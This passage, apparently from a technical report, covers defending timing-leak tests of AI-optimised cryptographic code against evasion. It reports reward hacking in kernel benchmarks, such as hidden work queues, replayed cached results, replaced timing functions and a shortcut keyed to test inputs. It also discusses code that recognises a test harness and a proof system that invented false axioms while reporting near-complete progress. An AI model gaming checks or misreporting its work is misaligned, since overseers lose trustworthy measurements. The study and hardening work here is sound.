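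Operating systems can provide a similar service between programs that take turns on a processor. The first program leaves traces in the caches and other internal memory, which affect the speed of the second. Ge and colleagues' approach, time protection, clears these traces at each switch and gives programs separate portions of the larger caches, which would take too long to clear. But clearing a cache takes longer if the first program changed more data, because the processor has to write the changes back to main memory, so the clearing time also leaks information. The operating system therefore pads the clearing time to the worst case.

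Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, built this into a RISC-V processor as a single instruction. It resets all the hidden state in the core and then waits until a set number of cycles after the timer interrupt that started the switch. A program can't shorten this wait. Because the count starts at the interrupt, the wait also hides any delay that leftover cache contents cause in the operating system's own code. At a clock speed of 1 GHz and a thousand switches a second, this would take up 0.3% or 2.1% of running time, depending on the type of cache.

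But time protection doesn't make a leaking candidate safe to deploy. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) are working towards a formal proof of time protection for the seL4 operating system. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, they state that an operating system isn't responsible for leaks from a program's own secret-dependent branches. Someone who times the replies will still see those leaks. The work also covers only a single core and leaves out shared memory connections, and the x86 and Arm processors in common use have no way to reset all the relevant state. A service that shares its processor with other users needs protection for both the timing of its replies and the traces it leaves behind.

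### Whether a speed reward discourages padding

When an optimiser's reward includes a leak test as well as speed, padding can usually increase the reward, even though it slows the code. If speed were the whole reward, the optimiser would never pad its code.

Suppose the reward is R = c × ℓ × s, where s is the speed relative to a constant-time reference that takes 100 microseconds. A leaking candidate takes 40 or 60 microseconds, depending on the secret. If the leak test catches it, ℓ is 0 and so is the reward. If the same candidate pads every run to 60 microseconds, it passes and scores 100/60, or 1.67. A candidate that runs in constant time without padding has to take less than 60 microseconds to beat that. Padding slows only the fast path, so it raises the reward whenever the leak test would catch the unpadded code.

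Some other scoring rules penalise padding even less. If the harness measures processor time instead of elapsed time, sleeping doesn't affect the score. If a candidate only has to beat a fixed target, it can use any remaining time for padding. The speed reward discourages padding when the harness measures elapsed time on the same inputs as the leak test and the slow path is much slower than good constant-time code. The padded version then scores poorly, and the search will tend to discard it.

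### Measuring more than elapsed time

Padding equalises one quantity, so measuring another can reveal it. Most processors can count the instructions a program completes. If a program executes 10,000 instructions for one class of inputs, and 8,000 followed by a sleep for the other, the running times may match but the instruction counts will not. These counts usually vary much less than running times, so a few runs may be enough. Constant-time code should execute the same instructions for every secret, so any consistent difference is a reason to reject the candidate. The exception is an algorithm that legitimately repeats a step a random number of times, for which the harness should supply the same random numbers to both classes.

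A candidate can still leak when its counts of instructions and memory reads are equal across input classes. The division in KyberSlash counts as one instruction whether it is fast or slow, and a table lookup counts as one read whether or not the data are in the cache. The tester can also count cache misses and mispredicted branches. If all of these counts match for every input class, the code is unlikely to contain a large shortcut that depends on the secret, though this doesn't prove that there is none.

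The spread of the times can also reveal a difference, because a path that waits for a deadline tends to finish at more regular times than one that computes until the end. If the noise is normally distributed, detecting a 10% difference in variance at a threshold of 4.5 takes about 8,900 measurements per class. Real timings have more extreme values and need more measurements, so quantile tests are a useful additional check.

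Recording both processor cycles and elapsed time also helps. Modern processors change their clock frequency according to how much power they draw, which can depend on the data. Dunsche and colleagues note that this can make running times vary even when the code follows every constant-time rule. A cycle count may not show the variation, because the number of cycles can stay the same while each one takes longer. Fixing the frequency makes small timing differences in the code easier to find, but the tester should repeat the test with the deployed system's frequency settings.

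Finally, the harness should repeat the test under load. It can send long blocks of requests, each block from a single class, in random order and at close to the server's full capacity, then compare the number of replies per second and the share that arrive late. It can also time a second program running on the same processor while the candidate works. In the server example above, a twentieth of a second at 900 requests a second was enough to reveal the extra 0.2 milliseconds, which sending one request at a time would never have revealed.

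## Preventing code from behaving differently under test

All the measurements so far (times, instruction counts and late replies) depend on the candidate running the same way under test as in use. But a harness doesn't use code the way a customer does. If something about the harness changes the candidate's behaviour, the test won't measure how the candidate behaves in use.

Code can behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Suppose a library stores a table computed from the latest key to speed up the next operation with that key. If a test harness repeats one key a million times, the library builds the table once, and the harness then times the fast path. On a server that receives a different customer's key with each request, the library builds the table almost every time, and the leak may be in the code that builds it.

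### What makes a harness recognisable

A harness usually differs from ordinary use in several ways. It calls one function thousands of times in quick succession, with inputs prepared in advance and often reused at the same memory addresses. Many harnesses check the answers first and time later runs, so the first few calls differ from the rest. The inputs may come in only a few sizes and a narrow range of values. The process can also be unusual, for example in having a timing library loaded and no network connections.

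*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest published example of code that reacts to such a difference. KernelBench is a set of 250 problems in which a language model must write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. One problem is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. A kernel written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked whether the input had the same dimensions as in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. It passed the correctness check with a reported 374-fold speedup. The model got no feedback from the harness before submitting the kernel, so a model can write code like this without a long search.

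The defences in this section deal with code that reacts to the test harness. They don't address an AI model that suspects an evaluation *while writing the code*. Such a model might write careful code for what looks like a test and careless code for what looks like a real job. Each program would then behave the same under test as in use, so improving the harness would not help. Testing an optimiser on sample tasks would therefore not justify trusting the code it writes later. The remedy is to test every candidate that will ship, in the form in which it will ship.

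### Evidence from speed benchmarks

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to speed up KernelBench programs, rewarding it for measured speed. The harness recorded the time on the processor's main work queue before and after each run, but some of the generated programs put their work on additional queues, which the harness did not wait for. Of 250 programs, 82 (32.8%) exploited this loophole, producing an overall reported speedup of 18 times that was entirely artificial. With better measurement and other safeguards, the final system achieved an average speedup of 3.12 times.

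The same training run produced programs that returned an unfinished result and did the calculation only when the harness checked it. Other programs stored each answer under its input's memory address and returned the old answer when a new input arrived at the same address. A few of those wrong answers were close enough to the right ones to pass. Li and colleagues think prompt instructions are not enough to close the timing loophole, and they changed the harness to wait for every queue.

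*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA benchmark, sorts the exploits observed into three families: hidden concurrent work, cached state, and tampering with the environment. The benchmark rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, found in 259 of them, was calculating at lower precision than the problem required. Another 134 replaced the timing functions, 100 hid work on a separate queue, and 67 stored results during the correctness check and replayed them during timing.

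One of their cases could easily have been a mistake. The program recorded a sequence of operations so that it could replay them quickly. The first pass calculated and stored the right answer, but the recording was empty because a component had sent its work to a different queue. Every timed replay therefore did nothing, and the right answer from the first pass was still in memory.

Entries written by people have the same problem. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* describes a competition entry that briefly held first place with a time of 1.203 milliseconds because it had cached its work and did none of it during the timed interval. The fastest version that stored nothing between runs took 29.932 milliseconds.

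### Faked speed and hidden leaks

All these programs faked speed, and none of them hid a secret. The weakness of the timing procedure is what carries over most directly to leak tests, because they time code in much the same way.

| What the candidate does | Effect on a speed test | Effect on a leak test |
|---|---|---|
| Works outside the timed interval | The time is too short | Leaks in the hidden work don't show up |
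| Replays stored results | The time is too short | A false alarm or a miss, depending on the inputs |
| Alters the timing functions | The time can be anything | Both classes can appear equal |
| Calculates at lower precision | There is less work to time | Usually none |

Caching can make a candidate fail one leak test and pass another. In a dudect test, a candidate that stores results is faster on the repeated input and fails. But if the harness draws both classes from small pools of prepared inputs, the candidate soon returns stored results for both, and their times match. The method of repeating each message 225 times to find an unknown condition has the same weakness. A caching candidate does the calculation once per message and returns the stored result the other 224 times. A leak in the calculation then shifts that message's average by only 1/225 as much, so a difference of 4.5 standard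 errors shrinks to 0.02 if the noise stays the same.

The evidence about motive applies less well to hiding leaks, because an optimiser rewarded for speed benefits more often from faking speed than from hiding a leak. The rates of 32.8% and 14.5% are therefore not estimates of how often an optimiser would hide a leak.

Hidden leaks would also be harder to notice than faked speedups. A program that skips its work may return wrong answers or appear to finish faster than the hardware allows, which Lin and colleagues treat as a reason to investigate. A leaking candidate does all its work, returns correct answers and runs at a believable speed. Customers may eventually notice that a faked speedup doesn't materialise, but nothing in ordinary use would alert them to a leak.

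### Timing from outside the candidate's process

The most direct defence against tampering is to keep the clock and the results in a process the candidate can't alter. Kario's double-blind setup does this by timing a server over a network. Running each candidate in its own process is not enough if the timing code runs there too. SOL-ExecBench uses separate processes so that one submission can't affect the next, but it also has to check that nothing has replaced its timing functions.

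According to the documentation of PyGPUBench, a benchmarking tool, code called by a Python harness can change the harness's variables and functions. Moving the timing into compiled code makes this much harder but not impossible, since the tested code and the timing code still share memory. A separate process would give stronger protection but doesn't suit very short kernels.

Running a leak test in a separate process from the routine it times makes the timings noisier. Suppose a routine has noise of 100 cycles when timed from inside its own process, and exchanging messages with another process adds noise of 1,000 cycles. The number of measurements needed to detect a given leak grows with the square of the noise, so the test needs about a hundred times as many.

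A tester can avoid most of this by timing long blocks from outside. The harness sends the candidate a million inputs from one class, and a separate process times the whole block. A leak of 10 nanoseconds per run adds up to 10 milliseconds per block. The harness also times each run from inside. If the inside times, plus a known overhead, don't add up to the outside time, the candidate is working outside the timed intervals or something has altered the inside clock. Slow changes in the machine no longer cancel out within a block, so the test needs many blocks in random order.

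### Fresh inputs, and checks on the timed runs

To stop candidates from replaying stored results, SOL-ExecBench copies the inputs before every timed run, shifts their memory addresses by 256 bytes each time and clears the graphics processor's cache. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes another problem, in which a candidate can request memory, receive the block that still holds the reference program's answer, and pass the check without writing a complete answer of its own. The harness prevents this by keeping the reference answer in memory until the check ends, so that the candidate can't receive that block.

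Zhang and colleagues also check each kernel on hidden inputs, made by multiplying the standard ones by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negated inputs expose the ReLU shortcut. Exploits that depended on the standard inputs affected 11.6% of problems. But the benchmark uses the hidden inputs only to check answers and still measures speed on the standard ones. A kernel that takes a shortcut on inputs between 0 and 1 and calculates everything else properly would pass all the checks and keep its inflated speed.

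A leak test therefore has to *time* the fresh inputs as well as check them. It should also vary their sizes across the whole range that the deployed program accepts. Zhang and colleagues keep dimensions fixed because specialising a kernel for one size is a legitimate optimisation, but for code that handles secrets, a size that appears only in the test makes the harness easy to recognise.

If the harness checks answers in one phase and measures time in another, a candidate can skip the work in the timed phase. The harness should instead save the output of every timed run and check it after the clock stops. Saving 10 million 64-byte signatures takes 640 megabytes. The harness has to save and check outputs in the same way for both classes, or it may create a timing difference itself. Checking every run stops a candidate from skipping work, but the candidate could still give correct answers at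 a different speed. Using the same runs for checking and timing helps prevent this, because the candidate can no longer distinguish timed runs from checked ones.

Some of these measures make the test less like ordinary use. If the harness clears the cache before each run, it never measures the candidate with a warm cache, which is the normal state on a busy server. Moving the inputs around in memory also adds noise. The tester should therefore run part of the test with cleared caches and fresh addresses and part without them, and compare the results.

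### Restricting what the candidate can observe

A cryptographic routine needs its inputs, some working memory and perhaps random numbers, which the harness can supply. The tester can usually deny it files, network connections, environment variables, new threads and clocks without affecting legitimate code. On x86 processors, the operating system can also block the instruction that reads the cycle counter. Without clocks or the cycle counter, a candidate can't pad its running time to a deadline or change its behaviour after a certain date. Blocking the instruction also stops the harness from using it inside the candidate's process, so the harness has to measure time from outside that process.

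Some legitimate code checks which processor it is running on so that it can choose the fastest instructions. The tester can instead have a trusted program choose from separate binaries, one for each processor. The same restrictions should apply after release, because the candidate could otherwise detect the test by checking for the sandbox.

Restrictions can also make code slower. SOL-ExecBench bans additional work queues, so some submissions can't fully reproduce the techniques used in the baseline they have to beat. Lin and colleagues accept this because large computations usually gain little from extra queues. A constant-time routine for one signature probably loses even less speed, but a server that relies on several threads could lose a lot.

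### How CANN Bench combines these defences

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors that has many of the same defences. Submitters get 20 public test cases for each operation, and the design reserves another 80 hidden ones for the official score. The harness starts a fresh process for each operation, rejects runs in which the timing functions can no longer be trusted, and gives no credit for speed unless it can attribute the measured time to the submitted kernel.

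The paper explains the principles behind these checks but withholds the details of what triggers them, whereas SOL-ExecBench publishes its harness. Secrecy makes a loophole harder to find, but an optimiser that receives a score after every attempt can still find one by trial and error.

CANN Bench's strongest protections were not yet in regular use when the paper appeared. Huawei had not released the system that runs the hidden cases. A second trial, which repeats the correctness check on fresh inputs, was off by default. The benchmark also restricts submissions that use several queues and leaves precompiled code to manual review.

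There is some evidence from live use that layered checks work. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues added fixed rules, limits based on what the hardware can physically do, and an AI judge whose confident findings became new rules to a series of competitions with public evaluation code. The share of submissions identified as hacked fell from 3.45% to 0.37% (152 of 40,998), though some hacks may have gone unnoticed. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses one AI agent to attack a benchmark and another to repair it. It draws on 15 known strategies against KernelBench, 11 of which target the evaluation procedure.

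### Measuring inside the real application

Another approach is to test the candidate inside the application that will use it. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes 31 programming tasks from accepted changes to widely used AI software such as PyTorch and vLLM. It inserts each new kernel where the application would normally call it, and a separate client program measures the time from sending a request to receiving the response.

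They argue that this defeats all three families of exploit. Work on a hidden queue either delays the response or leaves it wrong. Stored results soon become wrong because the application's state keeps changing over thousands of calls. The kernel also can't alter a clock in another process. They argue from the design and illustrate it with an example, which doesn't show how the benchmark would stand up to an optimiser searching for loopholes.

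The results show that code can pass isolated tests and still perform poorly in real use, even without cheating. On average, models produced kernels that passed every unit test in 43.23% of tasks, but only 18.71% also kept the application's accuracy and speed.

Running a leak test inside the application makes it less sensitive. Huang and colleagues report that their speed measurements varied by about 1% between runs, which is fine for judging speed. But suppose a request takes 100 milliseconds and varies by 1%, or 1 million nanoseconds. With a threshold of 4.5, the test would need about 450 million requests per class to have a 50% chance of detecting a 300-nanosecond leak. At ten requests a second, collecting both classes would take almost three years. An observer who can time only whole requests faces the same noise, but one on the same machine may not. A test inside the application is therefore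 best for finding large leaks and confirming that the candidate behaves as it did in the isolated test. The isolated test is still necessary for small leaks.

### Measuring again after release

After release, the tester can send requests from test accounts, with known keys, through the same route as customers' requests. The keys should be random and look like customers' keys, so that nothing distinguishes the test accounts from real ones. Using test accounts also avoids recording real customers' secrets next to their timings, which would create a new security risk.

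The tester can then calculate how much the difference between two input classes changed after release:

G = (m₁ − m₂ in use) − (m₁ − m₂ under test)

If the two sets of measurements are independent, the standard error of G is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two differences. *SpecBench* (2026) uses a similar comparison to detect reward hacking. It counts an optimisation as a hack if the public score, which the optimiser can see, improves but the private score, which represents the real goal, does not.

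A large G may mean that the candidate recognised the test, but a busy server can also change the timing. The tester can separate the two explanations by running the trusted constant-time routine in both settings and checking whether its G also changes. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes a related method for graphics processors, which compares a kernel's timing and hardware counters with a reference built from known-good runs.

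Measuring code in use takes time. Suppose test accounts make ten requests a second. With noise of 1,000 nanoseconds, a 10-nanosecond leak has a 50% chance of reaching a threshold of 4.5 after 810,000 requests, or about 22 hours. With noise of 10,000 nanoseconds, which is more realistic on a shared server, this takes about three months. By then the leak may have exposed real keys, so it makes sense to release a new candidate first to services with less valuable secrets, keep the old routine ready, and replace the keys if a leak turns up.

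### The remaining gap

Even with all these defences, a candidate can in principle recognise any test that differs from use in a way it can observe. Probability theory puts a limit on how much this can matter. Let a candidate's view be everything it can observe, including its inputs, memory addresses, stored data, clock readings and random numbers. Its choice of which instructions to execute depends only on this view. For any behaviour B,

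|P(B under test) − P(B in use)| ≤ D,

where D is the largest difference, between test and use, in the probability of any event in the view. If D is zero, the candidate can't behave differently. Its running time may still change, because load and cache contents affect timing even when the candidate can't observe them.

Small differences add up if the candidate can store information between runs. Suppose 1% of real requests have a length that the harness never uses. One request of any other length is almost no evidence of testing, but in real use the chance of 500 in a row is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A sequence that long is therefore strong evidence of testing, and a candidate that keeps count can detect it.

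The tester can prevent this by wiping the candidate's memory after every run, both in the test and after release. Starting a new process each time would take far longer than most cryptographic routines, but resetting a small block of memory is much faster. Wiping the memory does remove any speed the candidate gained by reusing earlier work. In the example, D for a single run is at most 1%, provided lengths are the only difference.

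A candidate with no memory of earlier runs, no clock and no access to its surroundings can react only to the current input. Recognising the harness is then an instance of the rare-input problem, in which the candidate behaves differently only on inputs the test is unlikely to include. The instructions that handle those inputs are still in the binary, even if no test triggers them.

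## Inspecting the code as well as timing it

A tool that analyses a binary can examine instructions that no test has triggered, and it doesn't need a clock. Most such tools check the constant-time rules directly. Let trace(p, k) be the list of branch directions and memory addresses that a program produces when it runs on public input p and secret k. The program obeys the rules if

trace(p, k₁) = trace(p, k₂)

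for every p and every pair of secrets k₁ and k₂. The tools differ mainly in how many values of p and k they cover. Take this piece of code:

```
x = a
if len(message) > 4096:
    if key & 1:
        x = x + b
return x
```

The first condition is harmless because the message length is public. The second makes an addition depend on the last bit of the key. A leak test that sends only shorter messages will pass this code.

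### Three ways to find the branch

TIMECOP tracks secrets through a single run. It uses Valgrind, a debugging tool that normally detects when a program uses uninitialised memory, meaning memory it hasn't written to. The tester marks the key as uninitialised. Valgrind then marks every value calculated from the key and raises an alert when a marked value determines a branch or a memory address. TIMECOP flags `key & 1` in one run with a 5,000-byte message, whatever the key is. With a 100-byte message, the program never reaches that line, so TIMECOP reports nothing.

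Binsec/Rel2 uses symbolic execution, which replaces inputs with unknowns and works out what the program would do with them. It analyses two runs of the machine code together, with the same public input and different keys. At the second condition, it uses a solver to look for two keys with

(k₁ & 1) ≠ (k₂ & 1).

The keys 0 and 1 are such a pair, so the tool reports them as an example of the violation. If the message is also treated as an unknown, the solver can find that a length of 4,097 reaches the branch. If no such pair exists, the result applies to every key, but only up to a limit on the number of instructions analysed.

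A type checker analyses the program without running it. The tester labels each input as public or secret, and the checker uses fixed rules to label every later value. The result of a calculation is secret if any of its inputs is secret, and only public values may decide a branch or an address. Since `key & 1` is secret, the checker rejects the program whatever the message length.

*VellSSLH* (Priya, 2026) describes a checker of this kind for C programs, with a machine-checked proof that every program it accepts obeys the rules. It also covers speculative execution, in which a processor guesses the direction of a branch and continues before it knows whether it was right. After a wrong guess, the processor can skip a safety check and read a secret. The checker therefore has a third label, for values that are normally public but may be secret after a wrong guess. VellSSLH adds instructions that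 overwrite such a value before it can affect anything an attacker could observe. The added instructions slowed X25519, a widely used key-exchange routine, by 1.86%.

Simple labels also reject some safe code. If the second condition were `(key | 1) == 0`, it would never be true, because the last bit of `key | 1` is always 1. TIMECOP and a type checker would both flag the condition, because it is computed from the key. Binsec/Rel2 would find no two keys that give different results.

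*DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) takes the simpler approach of running a function on a sample of secrets, sorting the executed instructions into 13 categories and comparing the totals across secrets. It treats any difference as a violation. The tool found every violation in a set of well-known examples. But it ignores the order of instructions and the state of the cache, so it would miss a lookup that reads a different table entry for each key, or a branch between two paths with the same totals.

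### What inspection adds to a leak test

The table shows how far each approach removes the four weaknesses of leak tests.

| Weakness | TIMECOP | Binsec/Rel2 | Type checking or proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the test | Removed for secret values, but not for public inputs that lead to other code | Removed for every input left unknown, within its limits | Removed |
| Rare inputs | Removed if the rare condition depends on a marked secret | Removed if the solver can reach the condition | Removed |
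| Padding or a coarse clock | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Different behaviour under test | Remains | Removed only for surroundings left unknown | Removed if the proof covers the shipped binary in any starting state |

TIMECOP can find a rare leak if the code responsible for it runs every time. OpenSSL's ECDSA leak occurred only when the top word of the inverted nonce was zero, but the library had to check that word for every signature. TIMECOP should therefore flag the check, or a later loop that depends on the inverted nonce's length, during one ordinary P-256 signature, even though the top word is almost never zero on that curve.

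If the rare condition depends on a public input, such as the message length above, TIMECOP needs an input that meets the condition, just as a leak test does. Coverage-guided search can supply one, and TIMECOP then has to run the code on it only once. Binsec/Rel2 can often work backwards from the branch to the input, even when the program compares the input with a 64-bit constant. If the program hashes the input first, Binsec/Rel2's solver would have to invert the hash, which is usually impractical.

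Padding doesn't hide a branch from any of these tools. They reject a candidate even when a trusted wrapper holds all its results until a fixed time, and rejecting it is often the right decision on a shared processor.

Code runs much more slowly under Valgrind than directly on a processor, and TIMECOP still needs a harness, so a candidate could take a different path under test from the one it takes in use. Symbolic execution avoids this only if the tester treats the program's environment as unknown. In the study described next, the researchers started Binsec/Rel2 from a snapshot of memory taken as the harness called the signing function, so the tool treated the data and settings stored in that snapshot as fixed. A tester concerned about code that recognises the harness should make those values unknowns, although this gives the solver more work.

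### Results on 15 signature schemes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is choosing new digital signature schemes that can resist quantum computers. In *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025) analysed 302 instances of 15 proposed schemes, where each instance is one scheme with one choice of settings. They used TIMECOP, Binsec/Rel2, dudect and RTLF, though not every tool on every instance.

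After discarding false alarms by hand, the researchers reported 26 issues to the developers, who fixed 5, acknowledged 10 without fixing them, and judged 9 to be harmless. The developers of one scheme had not replied about the remaining 2. The researchers did not try to recover keys, so they did not demonstrate an attack using any of these violations, even those the developers took seriously enough to fix.

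| | TIMECOP | Binsec/Rel2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the binaries | 10,247 | 598 |
| Places in the source code | 191 | About 25 |
| Alerts checked by hand | 76 | 24 |
| Share of those that were not real violations | 67% | 0% |

Binsec/Rel2 was more precise but covered less code. Every analysis reached the 30-minute limit or ran out of memory before finishing, even though the researchers had simplified the task by fixing the public inputs and treating only one byte of the key as secret. A run with no alerts therefore did not prove that the code was constant-time. In the sample checked by hand, TIMECOP found all the secret-dependent branches and addresses that Binsec/Rel2 found, plus 13 violations in code that Binsec/Rel2 never reached. Adjonyo and colleagues recommend dealing with Binsec/Rel2's alerts first, then using TIMECOP's for the rest of the code.

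False alarms can also be hard to recognise. TIMECOP flagged a check in a scheme called RYDE, and both the researchers and the scheme's developers initially thought the alert was correct. Binsec/Rel2 then showed that the condition had the same result for every secret, much like `(key | 1) == 0`. Another alert was about a loop that ran ⌈log₂ x⌉ times, where x depended on a secret. But x was always between 4,352 and 4,607, so the loop always ran 13 times.

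A tool with 67% false alarms is a burden for a person auditing old code, but less so when an optimiser can write another version that passes. But if every version of an algorithm would trigger alerts, the tester has to review and approve specific exceptions.

### What the timing tests missed

All five fixed issues were memory accesses at secret-dependent addresses. Two were in early versions of the schemes SNOVA and Preon, on which the researchers did not run the timing tests. The other three were in LESS and Mirath, and dudect raised no alert on either scheme. RTLF flagged a few instances of each, but it had a false-alarm rate of 9% and can't show where a timing difference comes from, so those alerts may be unrelated to the flaws the developers fixed.

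One probable reason is the choice of input classes. The signing time of some schemes legitimately varies with the public part of the key, so the researchers could not compare a fixed key with random keys. Instead they sorted about 210,000 measurements by single bits of the private key, one near the beginning, one in the middle and one near the end. In LESS, the secret addresses come from a random-looking stream that the program generates for each signature. A single key bit is almost unrelated to those addresses, so sorting by it averages out any timing difference they cause.

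Another likely reason is that total running time is a poor measure of this kind of leak, since lookups in a fully cached table may all take the same time. An attacker running a program on the same processor can still find out which part of the table the victim used by timing their own reads afterwards. Code could therefore pass a leak test that times only the signing function, because the function's total time doesn't vary, and still be unsafe on a shared machine.

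The alerts can also improve the leak test by guiding aimed sampling. TIMECOP and Binsec/Rel2 both flagged Mirath's matrix multiplication, which looks up products in a table. The tester can then form classes by table position, empty the cache before each run, and time a second program that reads the same part of the cache.

### Why the tool has to examine the compiled binary

Compilers can break constant-time code, so a check of the source or of partly compiled code applies only to the code at that stage. VellSSLH analyses LLVM's intermediate representation, the form a program takes in the compiler before it becomes machine code. Priya's proof ends at this representation, so the security of the binary also depends on assumptions about the last stages of compilation and the processor. Separate, limited analyses of the binaries succeeded in eight cases.

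Another reason to check the binary is that developers often write the fastest parts of a cryptographic library in assembly language, which tools for C source or intermediate code can't follow. Gerlach and colleagues found that OpenSSL's AES cipher accessed memory at key-dependent addresses when they compiled the library with an option that leaves out its assembly code. The cryptocurrency project Monero had been using that option, and removed it after their report. Testers should therefore analyse the build that ships.

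Tools that analyse binaries also have trouble with some instructions. Adjonyo and colleagues had to replace the processor's built-in AES instructions with a simplified stand-in before Binsec/Rel2 could analyse code containing them. An optimiser that uses new or unusual instructions for speed may produce code that the tool can't handle. The tester should treat this as a failed check, or review that part separately, because a lack of reported leaks in code the tool skipped is not evidence that the code is safe.

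LLVM's proposed constant-time selection function would let fewer violations reach the binary. Trail of Bits designed it to choose between two values based on a condition, without a branch. On 64-bit x86 and Arm processors, the compiler turns it into a single conditional instruction. On older processors without a suitable instruction, it uses masks. In early tests at ETH Zürich, the function stayed constant-time at every optimisation level tried, with little slowdown for most cryptographic operations.

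Not all compiler developers are convinced. In *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, a review of the change to Clang, Friedman (2025) was "still generally skeptical of this approach", and Arsenault (2026) was still asking for a missing test in May 2026. The function also protects only the selection itself. It doesn't prevent a secret from being used as an address elsewhere in the program or as an operand of a slow division, and Trail of Bits has so far only planned similar functions for arithmetic. A tester could require candidates to use `__builtin_ct_select` for every secret-dependent choice, but would still have to check the binary.

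### Proofs written by AI

Formal proofs used to take too much expert work to be practical for code that changes every few minutes, but AI systems have greatly reduced that work. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoProver, which uses a language model to write proofs and an automatic verifier to check them. CryptoProver proved the correctness of Curve25519-dalek, a library used in the messaging app Signal, in 11.4 hours for about $467. An earlier proof took three people five months, according to its developers. The comparison isn't exact, because people gave CryptoProver the top-level statements to prove, a library of trusted facts and the order in which to work.

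CryptoProver also proved an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher in 15 minutes, for $4.14. The proof covers the portable version but not the faster versions that use vector instructions. An optimiser would probably work mostly on code like those faster versions.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. One result shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

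| Proof | What it covers | Does it cover timing? |
|---|---|---|
| Curve25519-dalek, by CryptoProver | Correct output | No |
| ChaCha20, by CryptoProver | Correct output of the portable version | No |
| Test programs, by Claude | No memory errors, up to a set input size | No |
| Programs accepted by VellSSLH's checker | Secret-independent branches and addresses, including after wrong guesses | Yes, in the intermediate code and within its model |

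Sun and colleagues state that their result does not cover constant-time execution. Even the password check that stops at the first wrong byte could be proved correct and memory-safe.

Nothing in principle prevents an AI system from proving a timing property instead. Ordinary statements of correctness describe one run, whereas the constant-time rule compares two. The tester can get around this by treating the trace as an additional output of the program, then asking for a proof that some function g satisfies

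trace(p, k) = g(p)

for every p and k. The right-hand side doesn't contain k, so the secret can't affect the trace. For code with few branches, such a proof may even be easier than a proof of correctness, because it doesn't have to show that the arithmetic gives the right answer.

### When the optimiser also writes the proof

A verifier confirms that a proof establishes a given statement from certain assumptions. An AI system that can change the statement or the assumptions may get a proof accepted that doesn't show what the tester wanted. An early version of CryptoProver reported that it had completed 97.1% of the proof of Curve25519-dalek. An audit found 11 proofs that relied on axioms (unproved assumptions) the system had invented, 10 of which were false. Another 5 had broken proofs elsewhere in the library.

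The prompt forbade adding axioms and breaking proofs elsewhere, but no software enforced those two rules. Software did enforce a third rule, against changing the statement being proved, and that rule held through all 451 rounds. The researchers traced the invented axioms to long sessions in which the model's work had deteriorated. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45.

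The current version has eight automatic checks, which reject, among other things, new axioms, changes to the statement, edits to the verification tools, and attempts to copy an old proof from the project's history. Sun and colleagues note that these checks cover only the kinds of cheating they anticipated. If an optimiser supplies a proof with each candidate, the tester should keep the statement, the secret labels and the list of permitted axioms where the optimiser can't edit them. The tester should also run the verifier on a separate copy of the files.

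Software outside the proof can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with automatically generated inputs. The tests found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the verified program needs to run. Similarly, a routine proved to be constant-time could leak timing information if it calls a memory-copying function or large-number library that the proof doesn't cover.

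### Deciding what counts as secret

Someone has to mark the secrets for each of these tools, and their choice can cause both missed leaks and false alarms. Adjonyo and colleagues marked the whole private key as secret and nothing else. In many schemes the stored private key includes public data, such as a copy of the public key, so code that uses that data triggers a false alarm.

Marking only the private key can also miss real leaks. If an ECDSA program draws its nonce from a random number generator, the nonce doesn't come from the key, so it isn't marked. TIMECOP would then fail to flag OpenSSL's inversion of the nonce. The tester has to mark the output of the random number generator as well.

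Some secret values eventually have to become public. A signature depends on the private key, but later code may safely branch on the signature because the program is about to publish it. Many schemes also use rejection sampling, in which the program generates random candidates until one has the right form. The number of attempts affects the running time, but usually reveals nothing useful because the program discards the rejected values. Most of the violations that the NIST candidates' developers judged harmless were of this kind. Adjonyo and colleagues ask designers to state where each value stops being secret, since an outside auditor can rarely tell without studying the whole scheme.

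When an optimiser writes the code, the tester should make these decisions on the trusted reference version before the search begins. The candidate must not be able to remove marks itself. Valgrind accepts requests from the running program to mark or unmark memory, so the tester should reject any candidate that contains these requests and put the approved ones in the harness.

### What the rules leave out

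A tool can confirm only that code follows the tool's model of what leaks. The usual model covers only branches and memory addresses. It assumes that division time doesn't vary, so a tool that uses it accepts code with the KyberSlash leak. Adjonyo and colleagues extended Binsec/Rel2's rules to cover multiplications and divisions with secret operands, which raised the number of alerts from 267 to 598. Some were in the scheme MAYO, whose developers thought its secret-dependent multiplications were unavoidable, although the researchers suggested replacing them with a logical operation. Whether a multiplication leaks depends on the processor. On the Arm Cortex-M3, one kind of multiplication takes longer for some numbers than for others.

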